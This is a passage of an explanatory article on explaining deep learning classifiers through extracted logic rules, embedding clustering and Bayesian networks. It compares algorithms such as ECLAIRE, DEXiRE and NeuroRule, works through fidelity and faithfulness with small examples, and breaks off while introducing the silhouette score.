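# Explaining deep learning classifiers with logic rules, embedding analysis and probabilistic models

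## What the three parts are and what each contributes

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain a machine-learning model's outputs in terms people can understand. One approach combines three tools to explain a trained classifier: IF-THEN rules extracted from the model, an analysis of the embeddings that represent its text or image inputs, and a probabilistic model that assigns numbers to the rules. In *Explanation of Deep Learning Models via Logic Rules Enhanced by Embeddings Analysis*, Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2024) combined all three in one pipeline and tested it on a model that predicts which recipes people will like. Related work usually combines two of them.

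### Networks, activations and embeddings

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "like" or "dislike". The classifiers at issue here are neural networks. The standard kind, as El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe it, is a stack of layers. The input layer holds the features of the case (a person's age, a recipe's calories), the output layer holds the prediction, and one or more hidden layers sit in between. Each layer consists of units, and every unit outside the input layer does the same small calculation. It multiplies each number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f. The result is the unit's activation:

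activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias)

A common choice for f is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any sum z to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs on known examples are close to the correct ones.

Anyone with access to the network can print out all these numbers, but *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives several reasons why they are hard to interpret. There are too many of them, hundreds or thousands even in the networks of the 1990s. The effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others, so a weight has no meaning in isolation. The hidden units, which might have served as intermediate concepts, tend not to match anything a domain expert has a name for, because a familiar concept is spread across many units and each unit contributes to many concepts. This last problem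 would largely remain even if someone had the patience to read every weight.

Text and images add a further difficulty, since they arrive without ready-made features like "calories". A network therefore first turns each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar objects lie close together. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, set out the usual route for text. The first layer maps each token (a word or a piece of one) to its own list of numbers, later layers refine those lists, and a last step collapses them into a single list of fixed length, for example by averaging. To compare two texts, a program multiplies their embeddings x and y number by number, adds up the products, and often divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

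similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

This is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A text embedding usually has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, according to *LDIR* (2025), which proposes a shorter and more readable kind.

### Rules and conditions

An extracted rule has a simple shape, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, write roughly as:

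IF (x₁ > v₁) AND (x₂ ≤ v₂) AND … THEN class k

Each bracket is a condition, a true-or-false test such as "calories at most 558". AND joins the conditions within a rule, and the rule fires when all of them hold. OR joins rules for the same class, so the class applies if any of them fires. Logicians call this OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form.

Craven's smallest example shows the whole translation from weights to rules. The network has five yes/no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, which feed a single output unit. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the answer is "yes" when the total comes out above zero. Three rules describe this network exactly:

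- IF x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ THEN yes
- IF x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₅ THEN yes
- IF x₁ AND x₃ AND NOT x₅ THEN yes

In the rule with x₁, x₂ and NOT x₅, the conditions give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero, and neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower the total. Without the condition on x₅, the rule fails, because the total is −3 when x₅ is on and x₃ is off. All three rules include x₁, so the network never outputs "yes" without it, a fact that takes some arithmetic to find in the weights.

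In practice, extracted rules are approximations. Craven points out that an exact rule set exists for any network whose inputs and classes are discrete, since such a network can receive only finitely many different inputs. However, that set may be far too long to read. With continuous inputs, rules built from thresholds divide the input space along sharp straight edges, whereas a network's decision boundary is smooth and often curved, as Contreras and colleagues note.

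### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single decision. A global one describes how the model behaves overall. Many methods offer only one of the two, but a rule set can do both jobs, which is a large part of its appeal to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues: the rules that fire on a given input account for that decision, and the full list shows the general pattern. (Readers of the older literature should watch out here. In Craven's thesis "local" and "global" refer to whether a method extracts rules unit by unit or from the network as a whole.)

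A separate choice is whether to explain an opaque model after training (post-hoc explanation) or build a readable one from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for readable models. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, draws on more than 130 factors. By Rudin's account, it is no more accurate than a model with three rules about age and past crimes. The argument is strong when the data consist of meaningful columns, and a readable model is probably worth trying first there. It is weaker for text and images, the inputs for which embeddings matter. Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define for such inputs and that deep learning brings major gains in performance, at least for vision.

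Rule extraction is post-hoc, so the rules are a reconstruction of a network that is already trained. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, complain that researchers confuse this with methods in which rules constrain the model's output. Those constraints shape what the model can answer, while extracted rules leave the model unchanged and can describe it incorrectly.

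Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the standard division of extraction methods in 1995, according to how far a method looks inside the network:

- Decompositional extraction derives rules from the hidden layers, one layer or unit at a time, and merges them into rules that run from inputs to classes.
- Pedagogical extraction ignores the inside and works from the network's inputs and answers alone, typically by training a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network.
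- Eclectic extraction examines the hidden units too, but produces rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

The pedagogical approach, which *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces to Craven and Shavlik in 1994, is slightly older than its name. The boundaries between the categories are also not strict. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues classify DeepRED, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers, as decompositional, while Contreras and colleagues classify it as eclectic.

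### A Bayesian network with three variables

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct dependence. The arrows may not form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

Suppose the variables are whether a certain rule fires (R), whether a recipe belongs to cluster 3 (C), and whether the classifier answers "like" (L), with arrows from R to L and from C to L. The numbers here are invented. The rule fires on 30% of inputs, 40% of recipes belong to cluster 3, and the table for L is:

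| Rule fires | Recipe in cluster 3 | Probability of "like" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | no | 0.80 |
| no | yes | 0.40 |
| no | no | 0.10 |

The graph allows the joint probability to split into small pieces:

P(R, C, L) = P(R) × P(C) × P(L | R, C)

The split assumes that R and C are independent, because no arrow links them. With real recipes that would need checking.

The probability tables allow two calculations that a plain rule set does not. The first gives the probability of "like" when the rule fires and the recipe's cluster is unknown, which is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.86. This is also the rule's precision, the share of the inputs it fires on that the classifier assigns to the rule's class. The second gives the probability that the rule fired when we see only the answer "like". Over all inputs, the probability of "like" is 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.412, where 0.22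 is the probability of "like" when the rule does not fire. Seeing "like" therefore raises the probability that the rule fired from 0.30 to (0.3 × 0.86) / 0.412, or about 0.63.

### What each part lacks alone

A rule either applies to a case or doesn't, with no measure of uncertainty, so a rule based on thousands of cases looks the same as one based on six. Contreras and colleagues add that a rule set doesn't show how its features relate to one another, for instance that the right calorie limit depends on the eater's weight and goals.

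Rules over a raw embedding are also not useful, because a reader can't interpret a condition such as "number 417 of the embedding is above 0.083", even though it is valid.

The axes of an embedding have no readable meaning. Older text representations such as the bag of words did have readable axes, because each number counts how often a particular word occurs. But such counts cannot match a sentence with its paraphrase, and they perform relatively poorly on standard benchmarks. Researchers have tried to get readable axes without these weaknesses by making each number the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the text is about sports. Opitz and colleagues judged in 2025 that these embeddings did not yet seem as good as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that suits every text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) addresses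 another weakness, that people need a great many detailed questions to interpret a text this way, by arranging the questions in levels from shallow to deep. Readable axes are still an active research topic, so it would be unwise to assume that an ordinary embedding has them.

The weakness of the probability tables is their size. The table above needed four rows for two parents. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) gives the number as 2ⁿ for n yes/no parents, so ten parents need 1,024 entries and twenty need over a million. A full table would be far too large for a classifier with dozens of features, and data would run short before memory did, because most of a million rows would have no examples. The noisy-OR gate reduces the number of entries to n, provided that each cause acts on the result independently of the others.

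Each part supplies something another lacks, which is the case for combining them. The rules pick out the few features that matter most, which keeps the number of parents in the Bayesian network small. Cluster analysis groups nearby embeddings and replaces each long list of numbers with a single label that a rule can test and a probability table can hold. The Bayesian network gives the rules their probabilities and still works when some feature values are unknown. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly in *Neural-Symbolic Computing* that neural learning and inference under uncertainty may offset the brittleness of symbolic systems.

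Some information is lost each time one part passes its output to the next, though. The rules don't distinguish between recipes in the same cluster, even when their embeddings differ, and Contreras and colleagues concede that clusters do not always capture the meaning in the embeddings. A Bayesian network built only on the features in the rules can't recover a feature that the extraction step missed. The network's arrows may express a causal hypothesis about the data, but they are not evidence that the classifier itself uses causal relationships.

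### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often the rule set and the network give the same answer on a stated set of inputs, while faithfulness is whether the rules reflect how the network reaches its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates both from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. Some papers use "faithful" to mean only that a surrogate's predictions match the network's.

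Craven's five-input network shows how rules can match a network's outputs without reflecting how it computes them. Suppose x₄ equals x₁ in every example in a dataset. If we replace x₁ with x₄ in all three rules, the new rules still agree with the network on every example, so their fidelity is perfect. But the weight on x₄ is zero, so the rules explain each output by an input that the network ignores, and they can fail once x₁ and x₄ differ. For example, with x₁ and x₅ off and the other three inputs on, the new rules give "yes", but the network's total is 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so its output is "no".

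Such overlaps are common in real data. Rudin gives the example of a re-arrest model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the available data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race, which would give a defendant a false account of the decision.

It is easy to mistake a simple model's rules for those of the model it imitates. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a decision tree, at most three tests deep, to the predictions of a larger tree-based model, and the two agree on 92.1% of held-out cases. The tree's rule for one sample case tests education, and the comparison that follows treats the tree as if it were the larger model. The larger model may well use education, but 92.1% agreement doesn't establish that. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be more complex and still wouldn't establish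 which features the larger model uses.

High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy on the task either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. This is a regression task, so the scores are R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's output but only 0.67 against the real costs. A linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78 against the real costs, and the network scored 0.87. The surrogate therefore missed what made the network more accurate than a simple model.

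Fidelity still matters, since rules that often disagree with the network cannot describe it well. It is also easy to compute, whereas measuring faithfulness takes separate experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### The order of work

An extraction algorithm first derives rules from a trained network. If the network takes text or images as input, the analyst has to turn embeddings into conditions that a rule can use, then check that those conditions correspond to real structure among the embeddings and are not an accident of the clustering. The probabilities come next, followed by tests of fidelity and faithfulness. In practice, the early steps overlap. A rule can't refer to a cluster that hasn't been formed yet, so Contreras and colleagues clustered their recipes before they extracted the final rules. If a cluster fails its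 check, the analyst has to extract the rules again.

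## Extracting rules from the network's layers

The first decompositional methods worked on one unit at a time. In *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022) name Fu's KT algorithm as a pioneer. KT treats each hidden or output unit as a function that is true when the unit's output passes a chosen threshold and false otherwise. Algorithms of this kind then search for sets of incoming connections that are enough to push the unit past its threshold whatever the other inputs are. Each set becomes the IF part of a rule, as in Craven's five-input network.

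The search takes the most computation. A unit with 20 yes/no inputs has over a million subsets of inputs, and a unit with 50 has about a quadrillion. Shortcuts make the search feasible, but they reduce accuracy and tend to produce redundant rules.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used a more compact form, the M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Craven's three rules collapse into one:

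IF x₁ AND at least 2 of (x₂, x₃, NOT x₅) THEN yes

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions, since "at least 5 of 10" replaces 252 ordinary rules. Towell and Shavlik reported that their rules were nearly as accurate as the network and that people could understand them. But their networks were a favourable case because they had built existing rules into each one before training refined it, so many units probably had a recognisable meaning from the start. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) later applied M-of-N rules to image networks, using a parallel search that scores each rule on its error and complexity.

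Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm that queries the network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. TREPAN does not use the network's weights, so the size of its search does not depend on the number of hidden units.

In 2021 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues knew of only two decompositional algorithms that could handle a network of any depth: DeepRED and its optimised version, REM-D. DeepRED extracts rules from the hidden layers, starting with decision trees that predict the class from the last one. It then replaces each condition on that layer with rules about the layer below, repeating this down to the inputs. If a rule has three conditions, and each has ten lower-level rules that make it true, the algorithm has to write out every combination. One rule then becomes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and the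 next layer down multiplies the number again.

The early methods failed to scale because the number of combinations grew too quickly, both of inputs to a unit and of rules between layers. Many also assumed a single hidden layer or needed control over how the network was trained. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1996 proof by Golea that rule extraction from multi-layer networks is NP-hard, so no known method handles every case in polynomial time. According to d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, researchers gradually paid less attention to extraction as networks grew, until some began to apply it to selected layers or modules. Even then, extraction from deep belief networks, an older type of layered model, was fast and effective in the first layer but lost accuracy in higher ones.

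### ECLAIRE: replacing a whole IF part at once

ECLAIRE, the algorithm that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the second explosion by replacing the whole IF part of a rule at once (clause-wise substitution), while DeepRED replaces each condition separately (term-wise substitution). ECLAIRE needs the trained network and a set of inputs, but not their correct labels.

1. Run the network on every input and record the class it predicts.
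2. Take one hidden layer and record its activations for every input. Train a decision tree to predict the network's class from these activations. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule about the hidden layer.
3. Take one of these rules and mark each input "true" or "false", depending on whether the rule's IF part holds for it. Train a second tree to predict this mark from the input features.
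4. Keep the paths in the second tree that end in "true", and give each one the class from the rule in step 2.
5. Repeat this for every rule and every hidden layer, and pool the results.

The pooled rules classify a new input by majority vote, with a default class for inputs on which no rule fires.

A network with two yes/no inputs, two hidden units and one output unit is small enough to do by hand. Every unit uses the logistic function f, and the class is "yes" when the output is above 0.5:

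h₁ = f(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

h₂ = f(10x₁ − 10x₂ + 5)

output = f(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 15)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | yes |

In step 2, one rule about the hidden layer is enough for the class "yes":

IF (h₁ > 0.5) AND (h₂ > 0.5) THEN yes

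Step 3 marks the first two rows "false" and the last two "true". The second tree can predict these marks with a single test on x₁, so the final rule is IF x₁ THEN yes.

Term-wise substitution takes longer to get there. The condition h₁ > 0.5 holds when x₁ is on or when x₂ is on. The condition h₂ > 0.5 holds when x₁ is on or when x₂ is off. Combining them gives four IF parts:

- x₁ AND x₁
- x₁ AND NOT x₂
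- x₂ AND x₁
- x₂ AND NOT x₂

The first rule is correct, the next two are redundant, and the last can never be true. Four rules are easy to clean up by hand, but a real network can produce thousands.

The short rule, IF x₁ THEN yes, is correct for every input, but it doesn't show that the network processes x₂. Both hidden units respond to x₂, and the two effects cancel at the output. ECLAIRE links each hidden layer directly to the inputs, without reference to the other layers, so it can process the layers in parallel. However, its rules also don't describe how one layer's activations produce the next layer's.

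With C5.0, the tree-learning algorithm used in the experiments, the running time grows no faster than d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of inputs and m the largest number of units in any layer. This is much slower than exponential growth, but doubling the number of inputs can still multiply the time by eight. A sample of the training data is often enough. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues discarded half of the data, the time and the number of rules fell by about half, and fidelity dropped by no more than half a percentage point.

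ECLAIRE's best result came from artificial data. Each of 1,000 points had ten features between 0 and 1, and its class was "yes" if exactly one of the first two features rounded to 1. The other eight features were noise. Neither of the first two features is informative alone, so a decision tree, which picks one feature at a time, has no good first choice. C5.0 trained on the network's predictions produced no usable rules and agreed with the network only 53% of the time. ECLAIRE reached 91.4% agreement in about four seconds, and REM-D reached 88.2%. On average, ECLAIRE produced 87 rules and REM-D produced 3,337, though REM-D's number varied widely between runs.

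On the other datasets the hidden layers helped much less. The table compares ECLAIRE with C5.0 applied directly to the network's inputs and predictions, the simplest pedagogical method.

| Task | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | C5.0 fidelity | C5.0 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, immunohistochemical subtype | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
| Breast tumours, histological subtype | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
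| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

On the first four tasks, ECLAIRE leads by at most two points and uses two to ten times as many rules. It falls behind on letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, very few inputs satisfy any one IF part, and trees learn poorly from such imbalanced data. Treating the input features as another layer raised fidelity on letters to 64.7%, which is still too low for an explanation. REM-D and DeepRED reached about 4% on letters, roughly the same as random guessing.

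These results are a good reason to read the hidden layers when features matter mainly in combination. The evidence for doing so on ordinary tabular data is weak, and it is worth running the plain tree alongside ECLAIRE.

### DEXiRE: making the hidden units binary

Contreras and colleagues, some of whom later built the recipe pipeline, wanted shorter rules. Their algorithm, DEXiRE, makes every hidden unit two-valued before it extracts anything, because a unit that is always +1 or −1 can stand for "true" or "false" in a logical formula. It has nine steps:

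1. Run the trained network on the training data and record its predictions.
2. Copy the network, weights included, and replace its hidden layers with binary ones. During training, the copy uses a function that cuts every value off at −1 and +1. Then train the copy further (fine-tuning) to recover the accuracy it lost.
3. Record the +1 or −1 of every hidden unit in the copy for every training input.
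4. Group these values by class and find the most frequent ones in each layer. The result is the activation pattern of the class.
5. For each class and layer, build a Boolean rule from the units in the pattern.
6. Prune these rules. The algorithm drops unlikely terms and uses a satisfiability solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be true, to catch contradictions.
7. Learn rules that link the input features to the first hidden layer. With two classes, an extra layer learns one threshold per feature. With more classes, a decision tree does this job.
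8. Substitute the rules into one another and merge them into a final rule set for each class.
9. Measure the rule set's accuracy on the true labels and its fidelity to the original network.

The activation patterns can be useful on their own. One network classified banknotes as real or forged from four image measurements. In its binary copy, one unit in the second hidden layer was typically +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so it worked like a switch between the two outputs.

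However, the copy differs from the network that needs explaining. It starts with the same weights, but its hidden units have a different activation function, and fine-tuning then changes the weights. Contreras and colleagues present DEXiRE as an explanation of the actual model and not of a surrogate. That seems too strong, because the activation patterns describe only the copy, although step 9 tests the final rules against the original network's outputs.

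The binarised copy could differ greatly from the original network. In the copy for a breast cancer dataset, seven of the ten units in the first hidden layer and two of the three in the second each had the same value for every input. Contreras and colleagues treat such units as irrelevant to the decision. This is true in the copy, but the corresponding units in the original have continuous activations, which may carry information that binarisation removes. Before making claims about the original's units, an analyst should measure how often the copy and the original agree, and check whether the corresponding units separate the classes in the same way.

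Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on six small public datasets. In the table, "Conditions" means the average number of conditions in the whole rule set.

| Dataset | DEXiRE fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | DEXiRE conditions | ECLAIRE conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.90 | 0.93 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Banknotes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.90 | 0.86 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
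| Iris flowers | 0.95 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Wine | 0.87 | 0.84 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Handwritten digits, default setting | 0.43 | 0.81 | 37.6 | 81.0 |
| Handwritten digits, lower threshold | 0.79 | 0.81 | 44.8 | 81.0 |

(For iris, the discussion in the paper gives DEXiRE's fidelity as 0.90, so the lead there may be much smaller.)

Neither algorithm is clearly better on the first five datasets. Their scores differ by a few points, but the datasets have between 150 and 1,372 examples, and scores vary by up to eight points across the five test splits. DEXiRE produced shorter rule sets on three of the five datasets and ran faster on all five, though both algorithms finished within half a second.

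DEXiRE discards terms whose coverage falls below a threshold, 60% by default. At that setting, the rules matched the network on only 43% of the digit images. Lowering the threshold to 50% raised this fidelity to 50%, and lowering it to 25% raised it to 79%, with only seven more conditions. This is probably because people write the same digit in several ways, so few simple conditions hold for 60% of all the sevens, for example. Anyone who uses DEXiRE on classes that vary this much should try several thresholds before trusting the output.

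Most of the breast cancer rule sets from both algorithms include the same feature, a measure of the concave parts of the cell outline. Contreras and colleagues explain that this feature separates the predicted classes so well that nearly any rule learner would pick it. Agreement between two extraction methods is therefore weak evidence that the network itself relies on a feature.

### Searching for rules directly

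Some recent methods ignore the network's layers and search for a rule set that reproduces its predictions. Two of them use evolutionary search, which starts with a population of random rule sets, scores each one, and produces the next generation by recombining and altering the best. An alteration can add or delete a condition, shift a threshold, or swap one feature for another.

*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEXiRE-EVO and applied it to a model that predicts whether a firm will go bankrupt within a year. The data covered 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms, 6,695 of which defaulted between 2015 and 2024. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It has no hidden layers, so the decompositional methods above don't apply to it.

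DEXiRE-EVO evolves 120 rule lists for up to 500 generations with two objectives. The first is fidelity. The second is alignment with a separate explanation method, contextual importance and utility (CIU), which scores how much each feature matters to a given prediction. The search keeps the lists that no other list beats on both objectives, and the final choice among them goes by fidelity. One resulting list has two rules:

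- IF retained earnings are below −8% of total assets AND the firm is 9 to 40 years old THEN default
- IF cash flow is at most 2% of total assets AND the firm is at least 9 years old THEN default

Every other firm gets "no default".

Fidelity here means balanced accuracy, with the model's predictions as the reference. It is the average of the share of model-flagged firms that the rule list also flags and the share of unflagged firms that the list also doesn't flag. Only about 1.4% of the yearly records precede a default, so a list that hardly ever predicts one would still score well on plain agreement. DEXiRE-EVO's fidelity averaged 0.856 over three versions of the dataset, compared with 0.832 for DEXiRE.

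That gain is modest, and it doesn't show that evolution beats layer-by-layer extraction, because DEXiRE had no hidden layers to work on in this test. It learned rules from the inputs and predictions instead, so both methods were pedagogical.

A rule list with a balanced accuracy of 0.856 can also have low precision. Suppose the model flags 10% of firms, and the list agrees with it on 85.6% of the flagged firms and 85.6% of the rest. Both would then flag 8.6% of all firms, and the list alone would flag another 13.0%, so its precision would be only about 40%.

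Alignment with CIU rose much more, from 0.444 for DEXiRE to 0.684. But alignment was one of the search's two objectives, and DEXiRE did not optimise for it, so the higher score isn't independent evidence that the rules reflect the model's reasoning. The five representative rule lists make good economic sense, but this is partly because Fabbretti and colleagues picked them from a sample of 21, with a preference for those that used the most informative variables.

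*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) applies the same idea to neural networks. It scores a rule set by the share of inputs on which the rules give the same class as the network, and a second objective can reward having fewer conditions. A condition can also compare two features or raise one to a power, which ECLAIRE's thresholds can't do. Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data.

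Adding the second objective cut the average rule set from between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and split, to between 1.5 and 13.9, and accuracy on the task hardly changed. Much of the length of evolved rule sets is evidently unnecessary, so it's worth penalising length from the start.

These results don't establish fidelity, or how often the rules agree with the network, because the reported scores compare each with the true labels and not with each other. With two classes, the two accuracies only set limits on the agreement. On one diabetes split, the network was right 74.9% of the time and the rules 72.4%, so they could agree on anywhere from 47.3% to 97.5% of cases.

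Kodavanti and colleagues trained some of the networks on the middle 80% of the data and held back the cases with extreme values. On the held-back breast cancer cases, the network's accuracy was 0.759 and the concise rules' was 0.925. The researchers count this as a success because the rules generalise better, and it is one for someone who wants a good classifier. But the gap in accuracy means the rules disagree with the network on at least 16.6% of those cases, so they fail as an explanation and would give a doctor a false impression of how the network treats unusual patients.

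NeuroRule can also run without the training data. It generates random inputs within each feature's range, classifies them with the network, and evolves rules to match those classifications. This usually lowered accuracy, for example from 0.900 to 0.835 on one heart disease split. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that many random inputs lie in regions where training data was sparse and the network behaves erratically, and that the rules then reproduce this behaviour. Real inputs are better for explaining typical decisions, though random ones may reveal more about how the network behaves on unusual inputs.

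Bologna and colleagues' local algorithm, Fidex, builds a rule to explain a single decision. It starts with an empty rule and at each step adds the condition that most increases the rule's precision on the training data. It stops when precision reaches a target, 100% by default, or when it reaches its step limit. FidexGlo, the global version, runs Fidex on every training example, sorts the rules by how many examples they cover, and selects from the top until every example is covered.

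Fidex requires the possible locations of the model's class boundaries. For neural networks, Bologna and colleagues add a first layer that rounds each input to one of a fixed number of steps. Values on the same step are identical to the rest of the network, so any boundary must fall between steps, and the algorithm has a finite list of thresholds to try. A network designed with this layer can be explained directly. Adding the layer to a finished network changes the network, much as binarisation does in DEXiRE, though finer steps change it less. Ensembles of decision trees don't need the layer, because their own conditions supply the thresholds.

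On small tables the results were strong. For iris flowers, an ensemble of neural networks needed 4.5 rules on average, with 1.6 conditions each, and fidelity was above 99%. On images, fidelity on test data was over 96% for handwritten digits, about 93% for recognising happy faces and over 99% for finding cracks in buildings. These are high scores for image networks, but two details make them hard to compare with the others in this section:

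- When rules for different classes fire on the same input, FidexGlo keeps only the rules for the class that the model predicts. This uses the very answer that the rules are supposed to reproduce, so any score that includes such cases will be too high.
- Some new inputs trigger no rule at all. Bologna and colleagues propose running Fidex on these individually, which produces an explanation but again requires the model's answer first.

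The image rules are also hard to use. The crack detector needed about 1,100 rules with 14 conditions each, and every condition is a threshold on the brightness of one pixel. Bologna and colleagues make each rule easier to read by averaging the images it covers. For cracks, the average shows a dark spot near the centre on a bright background, which is plausible. Extraction also takes considerable computation, since one global extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

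### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the type of model. ECLAIRE and DEXiRE need hidden layers, and the 2022 version of DEXiRE works only on plain feed-forward networks, which excludes convolutional networks and transformers. For XGBoost and other tree ensembles, the options are a surrogate tree, an evolutionary search or Fidex. If the model can only be queried, the method must be pedagogical, such as TREPAN or NeuroRule. NeuroRule can work without real data.

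For a neural network trained on tabular data, a decision tree fitted to the network's predictions is a sensible first attempt. It takes seconds to fit and gives short rules, and in the ECLAIRE experiments it came within two points of ECLAIRE on four of the five tasks with real data. If the tree's fidelity to the network is poor, features may be interacting in ways that a greedy tree can't find, and ECLAIRE is worth using even though it produces more rules. None of the methods tested gave an acceptable result on the letter task, which has 26 classes. Explaining one class at a time may work better when there are many classes, but this is a guess.

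The choice of method also depends on how large a rule set the reader will accept. If the limit is about ten conditions, it makes sense to build that limit into the search, as NeuroRule does, and to report the resulting fidelity. DEXiRE also produces short rule sets on small datasets with a few compact classes, provided its coverage threshold has been tuned. Someone who only has to justify individual decisions can accept a much larger rule set, because only a few rules fire on any one case. Fidex suits this use because its rules are precise on the training data, but it requires a network that has the rounding layer or can be retrained with it.

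Unlike exact extraction, these methods don't guarantee that the rules match the network on every input. Rules for text and images also need readable conditions, such as tests for named image concepts or groups of similar texts, instead of thresholds on single pixels or embedding values.

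## Turning embeddings into conditions that a rule can use

A condition such as "coordinate 217 above 0.4" is useless to a reader because the axes of an embedding have no readable meaning. Labelling the axes wouldn't solve the problem.

Suppose two sentences have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their lengths and cosine similarity stay the same, and a classifier that starts with weighted sums gives the same answers if its weights are rotated the same way. But the condition "coordinate 2 above 0.4" is true of only the second sentence before the rotation and of both sentences after it. Two training runs can differ in this way, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 217, to have a meaning that a label could capture.

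A rule needs a condition that a program can compute from the embedding and a person can read. The condition might be the label of a group of similar texts, the on/off state of a unit that responds to something recognisable, or a test for a named concept such as "nose".

### Cluster labels

The simplest replacement is a cluster label, and the usual algorithm for forming the clusters is k-means. For a chosen number of clusters k, it tries to minimise

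J = Σⱼ Σₓ |x − μⱼ|²

The inner sum runs over the embeddings x in cluster j, and μⱼ is their average, the cluster's centre. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until no embedding changes cluster. Neither step can increase J, but the algorithm can stop at a grouping that doesn't have the lowest possible J. Analysts therefore run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

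k-means uses straight-line distance, whereas programs usually compare text embeddings by cosine similarity. Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes the conflict, because then |x − y|² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity).

Here are six invented customer messages. Their embeddings have only two numbers and are unscaled, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Message | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | parcel late | (0, 0) |
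| B | parcel lost, need it today | (0, 3) |
| C | parcel late, wrong address | (3, 0) |
| D | password expired | (8, 6) |
| E | reset password now | (8, 9) |
| F | password reset link broken | (11, 6) |

With k = 2, the centres are (1, 1) and (9, 7), and each cluster adds 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 to J. The lowest possible J for each k is:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 174 | 24 | 16.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

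J reaches zero when every message has its own cluster, so k can't be chosen by minimising J. The elbow method instead picks the k at the bend in the curve of J against k, after which extra clusters reduce J only slightly. Here the bend is clearly at 2. Real curves often bend gently, and two analysts can then disagree about where the bend is.

The silhouette score gives a number instead. For one object, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

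s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

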